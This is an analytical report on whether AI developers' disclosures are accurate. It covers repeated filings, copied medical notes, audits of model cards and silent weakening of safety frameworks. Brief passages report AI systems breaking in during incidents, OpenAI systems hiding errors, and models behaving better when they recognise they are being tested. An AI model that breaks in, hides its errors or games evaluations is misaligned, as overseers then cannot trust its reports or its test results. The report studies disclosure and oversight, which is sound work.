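Testing real developers would be more convincing but much harder, because there are so few of them. Suppose ten companies each file four risk summaries a year, and a regulator randomly assigns the long form to half of the 40 filings. The regulator then checks ten items in each filing against computing logs and test records. That gives only 200 answers per form. Even if every mistake were independent of the others, the regulator could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise in errors from 20% to 32%. Detecting smaller effects would take several years of filings, and by then the companies would have learned which ten items the regulator checks.

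## Do duplicate and repeated requests produce copied or conflicting answers?

Companies that file the same form every quarter learn which items a regulator checks, but they also learn what the questions mean and where to look up the answers. That practice could make their reports more accurate. Repetition could also make the reports worse, because companies can copy last quarter's answers.

A request is repeated when one body asks for the same fact again, each quarter or at each release, and duplicated when several bodies ask for it, as when three American states and the EU's AI Office all require an account of one incident. Repeated requests may lead people to stop checking what they send, although the practice may also train them to report well. Duplicate requests take up the time of the people who know the facts and may leave different versions in different offices, but a reader who has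 two versions can notice any conflict.

### Two answers to one question

Suppose two regulators ask a developer for the same 100 facts, and any employee who answers gets 10% of them wrong. If two employees answer separately and their mistakes are independent, about 18 facts will be wrong in only one report, and about one will be wrong in both. If the second employee copies the first one's answers, ten facts will be wrong in both reports.

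Both methods produce 20 wrong statements. But a reader who compares the two separate sets of answers will find 18 contradictions and can ask the company about them, whereas the copied answers contain none. (Real employees make less independent mistakes, because they often rely on the same faulty log.)

Under the American laws, a company can send the same incident notice to all four state offices. The extra copies take little work, but comparing them gives officials almost no chance of catching a mistake. The company must write a separate incident report for the EU, so comparing that report with a state notice is more likely to reveal an error.

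Two truthful reports could give different dates for the same incident, because the states and the EU Code word their questions about the date differently. A contradiction can also mean that the company has corrected itself, as Anthropic did when it raised its count of break-ins by Claude from three to four. If regulators punished every inconsistency, companies would have a reason to leave errors uncorrected.

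Anyone can compare a developer's system card with its published framework, but only officials could compare either one with the confidential incident reports and risk summaries that go to the states. An office that holds only its own copy would need the other offices to share theirs.

### The same households, four times

The US Consumer Expenditure Survey, which feeds into the official measure of inflation, shows how repetition can affect answers. Interviewers visit or telephone each household for four interviews, each covering its purchases over the previous three months. Many questions trigger others, so a "yes" to buying shoes leads to questions about the price, the month and who the shoes were for. The first interview typically took 75 minutes in 2018, so people had good reason to learn to say "no" to avoid the follow-up questions. Half of the survey's interviewers told a National Research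 Council review that this happened frequently or very frequently.

For *Panel Conditioning in the U.S. Consumer Expenditure Survey* (2021), Eckman and Bach analysed 10,416 people who had completed all four interviews. They found no decline in the quality of the answers, and later answers tended to be better. Their result in *Rotation group bias in reporting of household purchases* (2020) was also unexpected. According to Eckman's summary, people became more likely to give exact amounts instead of rounded ones. One plausible reason is that they learned from the first interview which receipts to keep.

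People who sit through four long interviews are presumably more patient than those who drop out, but the result also held for a larger group who had completed two. A more serious problem is that the answers may have been incomplete from the start. Eckman (2021), in *Underreporting of Purchases in the US Consumer Expenditure Survey*, put similar questions to 2,198 people in a web survey and randomly varied whether the trigger questions came first or alternated with their follow-ups. Eckman then used the difference to predict how people in the official survey would have answered if all the trigger questions in a section had come first. On this estimate, they were already underreporting purchases by about five percentage points in three sections of the first interview. If people learn within the first hour that answering no avoids follow-up questions, they have little more to learn about this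 in later interviews.

Households also had little to copy, since a family's spring purchases are a poor guide to its summer ones. A developer could more easily copy its previous summary of the risk from internal use, because most of the sentences will still look right three months later.

### Copied notes in hospitals

Hospital records are closer to such a summary. Doctors write a new progress note on each inpatient at least once a day, and they can copy text from the previous one. For *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) searched 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system for runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. Repeated text made up 50.1% of all text, and its share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. About 54% of the repeated text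 came from the same author's earlier writing, which is repetition in the sense used here. The rest came from other authors, who each had to write a separate document about the same patient.

The notes that doctors and nurses had to keep complete and update daily contained the most repeated text, while notes about a single event, such as a phone call or an operation, contained much less. If AI developers behave similarly, copying will be more common in quarterly risk summaries than in incident reports.

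Steinkamp and colleagues regard copying in medical notes as a rational response to a badly designed system. A record of a penicillin allergy stays true for years, and a doctor who copies it into today's note keeps it where the next doctor will look. But a mistake can be copied the same way, until there are too many copies for anyone to correct them all.

In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) measured how much text was copied into patient notes at an intensive care unit in Oregon and how many errors the copied text contained. Between 2017 and 2022, the copied share of notes by residents (doctors in training) grew from 42% to 56%, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. A reviewer compared the copied text in 173 notes with medication records, laboratory results and scans, and found 521 errors,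 with at least one in 86% of the notes. One doctor had copied "No new imaging" from a note two days old, although the patient had had two scans in the past 24 hours.

The study doesn't show that copying caused this alarming error rate. The reviewer hid the text that doctors had newly written, so nobody can say whether it was more accurate than the copied text. Omissions made up 61% of the errors, and some of the missing facts may have been in the hidden text. Notes with a larger copied share contained more out-of-date statements, but not more omissions or plain misstatements. Even for out-of-date statements, the correlation was only 0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and they made up just 11% of the errors. Their true share may be higher, because the reviewer classed the sentence about imaging as a misstatement even though it looks out of date.

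In the same study, residents typed a smaller share of their text on days when they had more notes to write than usual. Templates, which fill in text automatically, replaced more of the typing than copying did. The correlation with workload was 0.23 for templated text and 0.07 for copied text. Longer notes did not contain more errors. Grattan and colleagues did not check whether notes contained more errors when residents were busier, which would have been the most useful test of the workload explanation.

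Clinical notes with more templated text had fewer out-of-date statements, probably because some templates pull in the latest results. A large share of repeated wording is therefore weak evidence of carelessness by itself. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* reports that the share of repeated text in the typical note rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018. But in 2018, only 14.7% of the average note was copied, while 55.9% came from templates.

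### A few new words in an annual report

Companies also reuse much of their annual reports, and this repetition can help a reader notice changes. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) compared the reports that American public companies filed between 1995 and 2014 with the same companies' earlier ones. In one example, the medical products maker Baxter warned in its report for 2008 of possible additional charges related to one of its infusion pumps. The next year's report warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments".

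Baxter filed the new version on 23 February 2010, and its share price didn't react. Two months later, the *New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening the rules for such pumps, and then that Baxter was recalling its pumps. The shares fell by more than 20% in the two weeks around those articles.

The pattern held for companies in general. Those that changed their wording did worse afterwards than those that kept it, and the changes predicted lower profits and bankruptcies. An investor who bought shares in companies that kept their wording and bet against the others would have earned up to 7% a year more than standard models predict, or over 22% when comparing only the section on risks. Cohen and colleagues classed 86% of the changes as negative in sentiment.

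So the companies were checking the text they copied. Somebody at Baxter, for example, reread the sentence about the pumps and found it too mild. Cohen and colleagues suggest that fear of lawsuits may partly explain why so many changes were negative, since shareholders mostly sue over bad news that a company left out. Where nobody can sue or check, a company has less reason to reread the old text. An unchanged sentence may mean either that a company has nothing new to report or that it has stopped checking.

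Readers also have to look for the changes. By the end of the period, the average annual report was about six times as long as in 1995, and investors downloaded a typical one from the regulator's website only about 28 times immediately after its filing. A new system card from a leading AI developer probably gets more readers than that, but few of them will compare it with the previous one.

### Regular reports or reports of events

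Copying also affects how often it is worth requiring a report. Suppose a risk summary contains 100 true statements, and each quarter 5% of those still true go out of date. If the company copies the summary every quarter without checking it, about 19 statements will be false after a year. If the company instead filed the summary only once, the same 19 statements would be false, but readers would know that the document was a year old. The copied summary has a recent date, so it looks more reliable than it is.

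In September 2025 President Trump proposed that American public companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. Supporters argued that quarterly reports burden companies and push executives into short-term thinking. The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025) applied this argument to AI disclosures and concluded that their depth matters more than their frequency. It proposed a yearly section on how a company manages AI, plus a prompt notice whenever an AI incident materially affects the company. The proposal is based on a 2023 rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which gives public companies four business days to report a material cybersecurity incident.

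A notice about a new event leaves little old text to copy. But somebody at the company must first decide whether the event is material, and that decision works like a trigger question in the household survey. The Council collected 7,856 event notices about AI that public companies had filed since November 2022. It found that they almost exclusively concerned business matters, such as contracts and financial results, and rarely covered risks. This may be because few serious incidents occurred or because companies decided that the incidents weren't material.

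A quarterly report is due whether or not anyone has decided that a reportable incident occurred. A developer that wants to hide an incident must therefore leave it out of a document officials expect, which is riskier than never starting an incident report. That is a good reason to keep some regular reports even if much of their text is copied. The three states and the EU Code require both regular reports and incident reports.

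### Safety paperwork and the work it describes

Researchers who study industrial safety use the term "safety clutter" for procedures and documents that people produce for safety's sake but that don't make the work safer. In 2018 Rae and colleagues traced it to duplication, rules applied where they are irrelevant, and needless detail. It builds up because adding a safety task is easier than removing one, and because people add tasks after accidents but have very little to prompt them to review existing ones.

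In *Safety clutter* (2026), Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues tried to make the concept of clutter precise enough to use on building sites. They held discussions with 29 construction safety experts and spent about 200 hours with crews on 11 sites. They distinguish worthless tasks from useful ones spoiled by bad design, which matters when deciding which forms to abolish. They acknowledge that researchers have not yet established a direct causal link between clutter and serious injuries. The concept is only indirectly relevant to the accuracy of reports, because a duplicate form can be clutter and still be entirely accurate.

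The best-known example of false safety paperwork is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A safety case is a document that argues from evidence that a system is acceptably safe, and the EU's Model Report is similar. On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel caught fire on a hot pipe in a Nimrod over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, which the British government published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009), and looked back on it in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The safety case left 40% of the risks without proper mitigation, including the fatal one, and did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel lines ran close to hot pipes.

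Haddon-Cave listed a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. Many of the cases were long and repetitive, gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and recycled decades-old design documents. Auditors checked whether the authors had followed the process but rarely checked whether the argument was any good.

However, the Nimrod case fits the workload explanation badly. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the passage of Haddon-Cave's review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Regulators did not impose all the length, either. He says that consultants often padded safety cases to justify their invoices and to give them a "thud factor". The people at the aircraft's home base, who knew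 most about it, took no part in writing the safety case because nobody had consulted them, not because they were too busy. Very few of them knew it existed.

One disaster can't show how often such documents are wrong, but a Danish study measured the rate for a much simpler one, the surgical safety checklist. Surgical teams around the world use this checklist and are supposed to go through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, filmed 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen and compared the boxes nurses ticked in the patients' records with what the videos showed the teams doing.

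| Stage | Items on the list | Ticked in the record | Completed on video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anaesthesia | 15 | 80% | 40% |
| Before the first incision | 8 | 95% | 47% |
| Before the patient leaves | 5 | 92% | 57% |
| Whole checklist | 28 | 89% | 47% |

On average, nurses recorded about 25 of the 28 items as done, and the teams completed about 13. The researchers counted an item as completed only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so a nurse who silently checked the patient's consent form would appear to have made a false entry. That can't explain the whole gap. The teams skipped the last stage in nine of the 45 operations, but staff recorded it as done in about 42, so they must have recorded some checks that never took place.

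The eight items before the incision typically took about 42 seconds. Møller and colleagues did not vary how often the teams used the list, so they can't show that ticking it at every operation made staff stop thinking about it. The nurses didn't tick everything automatically, and in 14 of the operations they left more than a third of the first stage blank.

### When an AI system writes the draft

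AI developers can use their own models to write much of their reports. A model can draft all the filings in minutes, which should help a great deal if tedium is what makes reports careless. But somebody still has to find out whether the monitoring worked last quarter, which is harder than drafting, and a model that drafts from the company's files will repeat any errors in them. Grattan and colleagues mention a growing concern in medicine that errors in copied notes could end up in text that AI systems write. AI agents can also help look for the facts, but those that Anthropic used to search its transcripts missed an incident.

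Whether an AI-drafted report is more accurate than an employee's depends on how many of the draft's errors the reviewer catches. Suppose a report makes 200 factual statements, and a careful employee gets four wrong (2%) while an AI draft gets six wrong (3%). The reviewer has to catch a third of the AI draft's errors to match the employee's accuracy. A reviewer who catches half leaves three errors, while one who skims a fluent draft and catches one in ten leaves more than five.

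AI drafting could also make errors harder for outsiders to find. Steinkamp and colleagues could detect only text that doctors had repeated word for word. A model can reword an outdated statement from last quarter, and a regulator who looks for copied passages will miss it. A model can also make all the filings consistent, which removes the contradictions that might have alerted a reader to a mistake.

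### Comparing the filings

Officials could check how AI developers answer duplicate and repeated requests by comparing the filings they already receive. To study duplication, the state offices and the AI Office would have to share their files on the same incident or model. They would list the facts that appear in more than one filing, such as when the incident began or which safeguards failed, and note where the answers disagree. They would then need the developer's logs to tell which contradictions are mistakes and which come from later corrections or different definitions. They would need the logs just as much where the answers agree, because copied answers will agree even when they are wrong.

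Officials can best detect outdated copied answers by checking facts that have changed since the previous filing, because a copied sentence about an unchanged fact is still correct. Suppose officials follow 30 facts at each of ten developers through four quarterly summaries. Each fact could change between one summary and the next, which gives 900 possible changes. If a fifth of these occur, officials have 180 changed facts to check. If developers still report the old version of 36, then 20% of the changed facts are out of date, with a margin of about six percentage points either way. The real margin would be wider, because a developer that forgets to update one fact has probably forgotten others.

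To learn whether quarterly reporting is too frequent, officials need to compare developers that report quarterly with developers that report less often, because the share of quarterly summaries that are stale would not show this on its own. California's law permits schedules other than every three months, so the state could ask a randomly chosen half of the large developers to file every six months and check both groups' year-end summaries against the logs.

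## What audits of model cards and safety frameworks measure

Few people outside government have the power to check a risk summary against a developer's logs. Other researchers have to work with the documents that developers publish, and they have audited tens of thousands of them. The main audits record only whether a document contains a piece of information, so they are good evidence that AI disclosures are incomplete but almost no evidence about whether they are accurate.

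### Marking items present or absent

An audit of this kind needs a list of items, a scoring rule and a reader to apply it. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) scored ten model cards against 43 ethical requirements, mostly drawn from published guidelines. A card got a 1 for each requirement it addressed and a 0 for each one it didn't. All ten cards explained the quality of the model's data, training or results. Six assessed the risks of using the model, and none explained how the developer protected it against outside attacks.

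Under this rule, a developer that describes its training data as carefully screened gets a 1 whether or not anybody screened the data.

Audits can use software when there are too many model cards for people to read. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. Their program searched each card for keywords, so a mention of CO2, for example, counted as a section on environmental impact. It found a section on training in 74.3% of the cards, one on limitations in 17.4%, one on evaluation in 15.4% and one on environmental impact in 2.0%.

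Of the 639 environmental sections, 542 matched the template text of two tools that build a model and write part of its card automatically. That leaves 97 sections, or about one card in 330, that developers may have written themselves. Developers evidently publish more complete cards when software writes part of them, as the workload explanation would predict. But nobody checked the emissions figures, so this result is only about completeness.

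Liang and colleagues also had a Hugging Face employee write detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took 40 minutes on average and ran to about 600 words. The effort of writing a card is therefore a poor reason to leave a widely used model without one, though running the tests that a system card describes takes far longer.

A keyword search can also miss information that is there. If a program looks for "limitations" and the developer has written "known issues", the audit will wrongly record the limitations as missing. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and the documentation of five leading models, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 labels, evaluation under 52, and even licences under eight.

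### Scores for the leading developers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of the best-known audit of AI companies. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the computing power it used to train its main model. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. The average total was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

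High agreement between readers is a sign that the scoring rule is clear, but the disclosures may still be false. Two careful readers can agree that a card contains a figure for training compute even when the figure is wrong.

It is also hard to tell from the scores whether disclosure is getting better or worse. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, which Wan and colleagues describe as a deterioration. But they had introduced 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged and deliberately made several of the others stricter, so much of the fall could come from harder questions. Some of it does reflect reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

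An audit can mark information as missing when a company has in fact published it. Six of the 13 companies had not submitted reports, so the team searched their public documents and had an AI agent do the same. On average, the agent found relevant information that the human readers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts still had to check its results.

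The team then sent all 13 companies their draft scores. The companies clarified, corrected or otherwise updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, which raised the average score by nearly ten points. If Wan and colleagues had counted corrections of false statements separately from clarifications, they would have had a rough measure of accuracy.

The Index contains one of the few direct signs of reporting burden in AI. Fourteen companies submitted reports in 2024 but only seven did in 2025, although companies had four weeks to prepare and could ask for two more. One company that declined said its team was too busy. If that was true, the result of its workload was a missing report rather than a false one. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, which Wan and colleagues attribute to the effort those companies put in.

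*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, scores 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion had a scale from 0% to 100%, and a company that "may consider" a safeguard scored lower than one that "will" adopt it. One researcher proposed each score and two others reviewed it. The median framework scored 18% and the best, Anthropic's, scored 34%. A framework that combined the best passage from any company on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have scored higher by using what others had already written.

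Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company can earn good marks for defining danger thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising to hire outside auditors who turn out to be incompetent. They also acknowledge that a company with strong safeguards that it never wrote down will score badly. And a framework consists largely of promises, which a reader can't verify from the text. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card.

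A company's score also depends heavily on what the auditors look for. xAI scored 14 out of 100 in the Transparency Index and 16% for its safety framework, but about 80% in the AI Transparency Atlas. The Atlas used votes from three language models to decide whether public documents covered a topic in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. The three audits examined different documents, written at different times, and the Atlas gave 45% of its weight to safety tests and critical risks. None of the three scores is a definitive measure of xAI's transparency, and none measures the accuracy of its disclosures.

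The Atlas is most impressive for its price. Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models for less than $3 in total, so a regulator could check every filing for gaps at almost no cost. The gaps were large. By their weighting, the 50 models could have earned 200 points for documenting tests of deceptive behaviour, and they lost 148 of them. (The paper gives the number of subsections it scored as 23, but its own list has 36. A completeness audit of the paper would find the number present and move on.)

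### A full score for a false card

Two companies could build identical models, run identical tests on them, and each publish a model card. An auditor would then mark five items on each card as present or absent.

| Item | The truth | Card A | Card B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 3 April | 3 April | 3 April |
| Training compute | 1.08 × 10^26 operations | 0.9 × 10^26 | 1.08 × 10^26 |
| Failed safety tests | 2 of 20 | None | 2 of 20 |
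| Chance that the model could help someone build a weapon | Nobody knows | Low | Not known |
| Incidents during testing | One, still under investigation | None | Left blank |
| Items marked present | | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Card A gets full marks, although three of its answers are false and a fourth is a guess. One of the false answers puts the model below the US threshold for regulation. Card B contains nothing false but loses two marks, because the auditor gives no credit for "not known" or for a blank. "Not known" was the best possible answer, but the blank is a real fault because it leaves out an incident that readers should know about.

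If a regulator scored cards this way, company B would also have a reason to write "low". In the Slovenian business survey, the statistical office similarly accepted invented percentages, which were harder to detect than blanks.

The Transparency Index avoids part of this problem. A company gets the point if it discloses that it doesn't have a fact and names the party that does, such as a cloud provider that knows how much electricity training used. The rule can't help with a question like the chance of a catastrophe, because no other party has the answer.

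Even when experts do the grading, a company can lead the industry in disclosure and still lack a fact that the public wants. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Krishan (2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, and that Anthropic led in five of six domains. Yet when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a reported link between the company's technology and a missile strike on a school in Iran, he conceded that he didn't know how the system had been used.

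An audit may find no reported safety test for a model for several reasons. In *Position*, a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) checked the public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. They recorded whether each model had a card and whether it reported tests concerning children, explicit content in general or child abuse material. Nine models had cards. Only the cards for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 reported tests on all three subjects. The card for DALL-E 3 covered explicit content alone, and the other six covered none of them.

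Kale and colleagues warn that developers may have safeguards, such as a good safety filter, that they don't document. Developers may also have no test to report, because deliberately generating such material is illegal in the United States, even for testing. Some therefore test with harmless substitutes, and others skip the tests. A detailed card could also show offenders which models are easiest to misuse. An empty cell in the audit could therefore result from carelessness, concealment, a legal barrier or reasonable caution, and the audit can't show which.

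### How to test whether a card is true

Finding out that a model card is false requires evidence from outside the card, such as the developer's records, a repeat of the reported test or a second document about the same fact.

An auditor with the developer's records would quickly find the two failed tests, but outsiders seldom see those records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore argues for independent auditors with secure access to non-public information. Records can also be wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI revealed that some of its AI systems had hidden errors, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). If an AI agent reports on its own work, an auditor should check that report against something the agent did not write, such as an automatic log of the commands it ran.

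Outsiders who repeat a developer's test don't have to trust the developer as much, but they need more material from it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal addressed to a leading AI conference, sets out what an outsider would need to check several common types of claim. To check a claim that a model refuses 99% of "jailbreak" prompts, which are worded to get around its safeguards, the outsider would need the prompts, the written principles behind the model's training, the rule for deciding what counts as a refusal, and the same version of the model. Developers typically keep the prompts secret and don't publish the scoring rule.

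Those details determine whether a different result casts doubt on the developer's. Suppose the developer's 99% came from 1,000 prompts, and an outsider who tries another 1,000 gets 97%. If both samples came at random from the same collection, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 tries, so the developer would need to explain it. But if the outsider had to write new prompts, those prompts may have been harder, and the developer could dismiss the result, perhaps rightly.

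Even an exact repeat of a test would confirm only the score. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) concerns models that recognise when they are being tested, and proposes a method for limiting the claims developers draw from such tests. A model that behaves better when tested would refuse 99% of the prompts in both the original test and the repeat, but fewer of them in ordinary use. The number on the card would be right, but it would mislead a reader who took it to describe ordinary use.

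Comparing two documents is the easiest check. An auditor could compare a system card with an outside evaluator's report on the same model, or with the company's framework. As with duplicate filings, a contradiction is a reason to ask questions, but the documents may agree only because one writer copied from the other. Comparison also can't remove the bias that arises because developers choose what to publish. *The Evaluation Differential* calls these disclosures "strategic acts" and says its own analysis is subject to any selection bias in them.

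### Corrections and disputes since 2025

Few disclosures have gone through any of these checks, and the list of documented corrections and disputes is short.

The clearest correction is Anthropic's, to its July 2026 report on the break-ins by Claude. The original report omitted a fourth incident and gave an explanation that was too favorable to the model. Anthropic found and corrected both errors itself, and attributed them partly to haste. This gives the workload explanation some support, but staff were rushing to finish one public report, and there is no sign that overlapping forms had worn them out. Brinsa (2026), in *Safe, as They See It*, draws a different lesson from the revised account, that a system of AI certification would depend on who gets to read the evidence.

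OpenAI had not disclosed the German wiki matter before Reuters reported it. OpenAI confirmed the story and replied that the industry had no standard for such disclosures. Workload is unlikely to explain the omission, because a notice would have been short. Since the only known fault is an omission, the case is evidence of incomplete disclosure rather than a false statement.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that its statements about ChatGPT's safety were false. If they are right, workload is very unlikely to be the reason, because a company short of time can make fewer claims about its product.

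Google and xAI each released a model without the documentation they had apparently promised. Google said its model card was coming. Overwork could explain why a card was late, but not why a company decided to launch the model without one.

None of these cases involves a company that demonstrably got a fact wrong because it had too many reports to file. This is only weak evidence against the workload explanation, because the oldest of the state reporting laws has been in force for less than a year and the disputed statements were mostly voluntary. Careless errors in routine answers, such as the wrong number of training tokens in a system card, would also be less likely to be leaked or to interest reporters than a hidden incident involving rogue agents.

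The cases also can't show how common false disclosures are, because each was discovered through unusual effort, such as a company searching its own transcripts or employees talking to a reporter. As with incident counts, a company that searches hard for its mistakes will seem to make more of them.

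## Are the gaps in AI disclosures careless or self-serving?

Looking at which facts are missing from a report can help show whether the gaps are careless or self-serving. Suppose a developer has ten incidents in a year, one at each severity from 1 to 10, so the average severity is 5.5. If an employee carelessly leaves out three at random, the expected average of the rest is still 5.5. If the employee leaves out the three worst, the average falls to 4. Both reports are 70% complete, so an audit that only counted the gaps would score them the same.

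There are 120 ways to leave out three incidents from ten, and only one of them removes the three worst. A regulator who found exactly those three missing would have good reason to doubt that the omission was accidental.

But careless omissions can also favor the developer. Suppose there are ten incidents, with severities from 1 to 10, and each takes as many hours to write up as its severity, for a total of 55 hours. An employee who has only 28 hours and wants to finish as many as possible will write up the seven mildest, which take all 28. The report again leaves out the three worst, although the employee had no wish to hide them. The direction of the gaps is better evidence of motive than their number, but it can't rule out carelessness if the embarrassing facts also take the most work to report.

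This test works only if someone knows what a disclosure leaves out. Outsiders rarely know that about incidents, but they can find out for safety frameworks. When a developer revises its framework, readers can usually get both versions, list the changes, and see which ones the developer told them about. The measurement explanation hardly applies here, because the developer can compare the two texts itself.

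### How to count a silent change

For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks and anything each developer had published about its revisions. Seven developers had published more than one version. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. A commitment is any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, however weakly, so "we may consult outside experts" counts.

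A commitment can stay the same, become stronger or weaker, disappear, move to another document, or be newly added. Zhu calls a change material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, how much the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, as is dropping an item from a list that begins with "including". Rewording a sentence without changing its force is not material, nor is dropping an item from a list that begins with "for example".

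Zhu then classified each change by what a reader would learn from the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. A change is "announced" if the reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is "partially announced" if the account mentions the commitment or its general subject but not the direction or substance of the change, and "silent" if the account mentions neither the commitment nor its subject.

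Microsoft only partly announced one change in the 2026 revision of its framework. The company had promised to discuss improvements to the framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. Microsoft described this in the changelog as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so a reader would learn that the schedule had changed but not that the reviews could now be half as frequent.

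The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

- Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so the rates cover the other eight, by six developers. These contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The strict rate is (118 + 134) ÷ 392, or 64%, and the lenient rate is 118 ÷ 392, or 30%.

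Both rates depend on how finely a researcher divides the text. Splitting one promise into three creates more changes for a developer to leave out. When Zhu counted by section, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Both rates measure how complete a developer's account is, not how accurate.

### Which changes the developers left out

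Across all 12 revisions, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Axios reported that human reviewers for the July 2026 AI Safety Index also judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at certain danger thresholds.

The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments, however. If every new commitment counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 48% of the total. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made one part of a commitment stronger and another part weaker. Without these mixed cases, the share falls from 75% to 70%.

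Weakening a framework does not make it inaccurate, so the test of honesty is whether developers were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. By the strict standard, they failed to announce 130 of 187 weakenings (70%) and 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%).

Zhu summarises the gap with an odds ratio of 2.12. The odds of silence were 130 to 57 (2.28) for weakenings and 28 to 26 (1.08) for strengthenings, so they were about twice as high for weakenings. If the changes were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 45 tries. But the same few people usually decide what to say about a whole revision, so the changes aren't independent and the result is less certain than that.

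The table breaks the figures down by revision, using the strict standard.

| Revision | Items listed in the account | Words in the account | Material changes not fully announced | Weakenings not fully announced | Strengthenings not fully announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 11 | 4,710 | 44 of 79 | 21 of 47 | 6 of 10 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 3 | 14,274 | 58 of 86 | 43 of 56 | 3 of 4 |
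| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 12 | 1,971 | 24 of 42 | 19 of 30 | 1 of 2 |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 3 | 863 | 24 of 32 | 17 of 17 | 4 of 7 |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 358 | 13 of 27 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 10 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 7 | 1,353 | 54 of 81 | 6 of 11 | 6 of 13 |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 6 | 291 | 18 of 21 | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 3 | 2,139 | 17 of 24 | 10 of 11 | 3 of 4 |

In seven of the eight revisions, the developer was less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. But several of these comparisons rest on only two or four strengthenings, and much of the overall gap comes from Google DeepMind, which fully announced none of its 23 weakenings. Without DeepMind's two revisions, developers did not fully announce 107 of 164 weakenings (65%) and 22 of 37 strengthenings (59%), and the odds ratio falls from 2.12 to about 1.3.

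The gap also nearly disappears under the lenient standard. Developers were completely silent about 61 of the 187 weakenings (33%) and 16 of the 54 strengthenings (30%), but they partially announced 37% of weakenings and only 22% of strengthenings. They were about as likely to mention the subject of a weakening as that of a strengthening, but less likely to make clear what they had changed when it was a weakening.

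Partial announcement is also the category on which coders agree least. A version of Anthropic's Claude first coded all 710 commitments. Zhu reviewed 244 of them individually and later re-examined 249 on which repeat runs had disagreed. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50. When they had to choose between announced, partially announced and silent, their agreement with Zhu was 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Almost all the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

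No human coded independently of Zhu, who also wrote the coding rules. Anthropic, whose models did the coding, is one of the companies under study. Zhu's re-examination and the review after it cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, mostly by reclassifying silent changes as partially announced, but the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The direction result also held, though the gap shrank from 25 percentage points to 18. Still, a few independent human coders would make it much more convincing.

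### What the companies did mention

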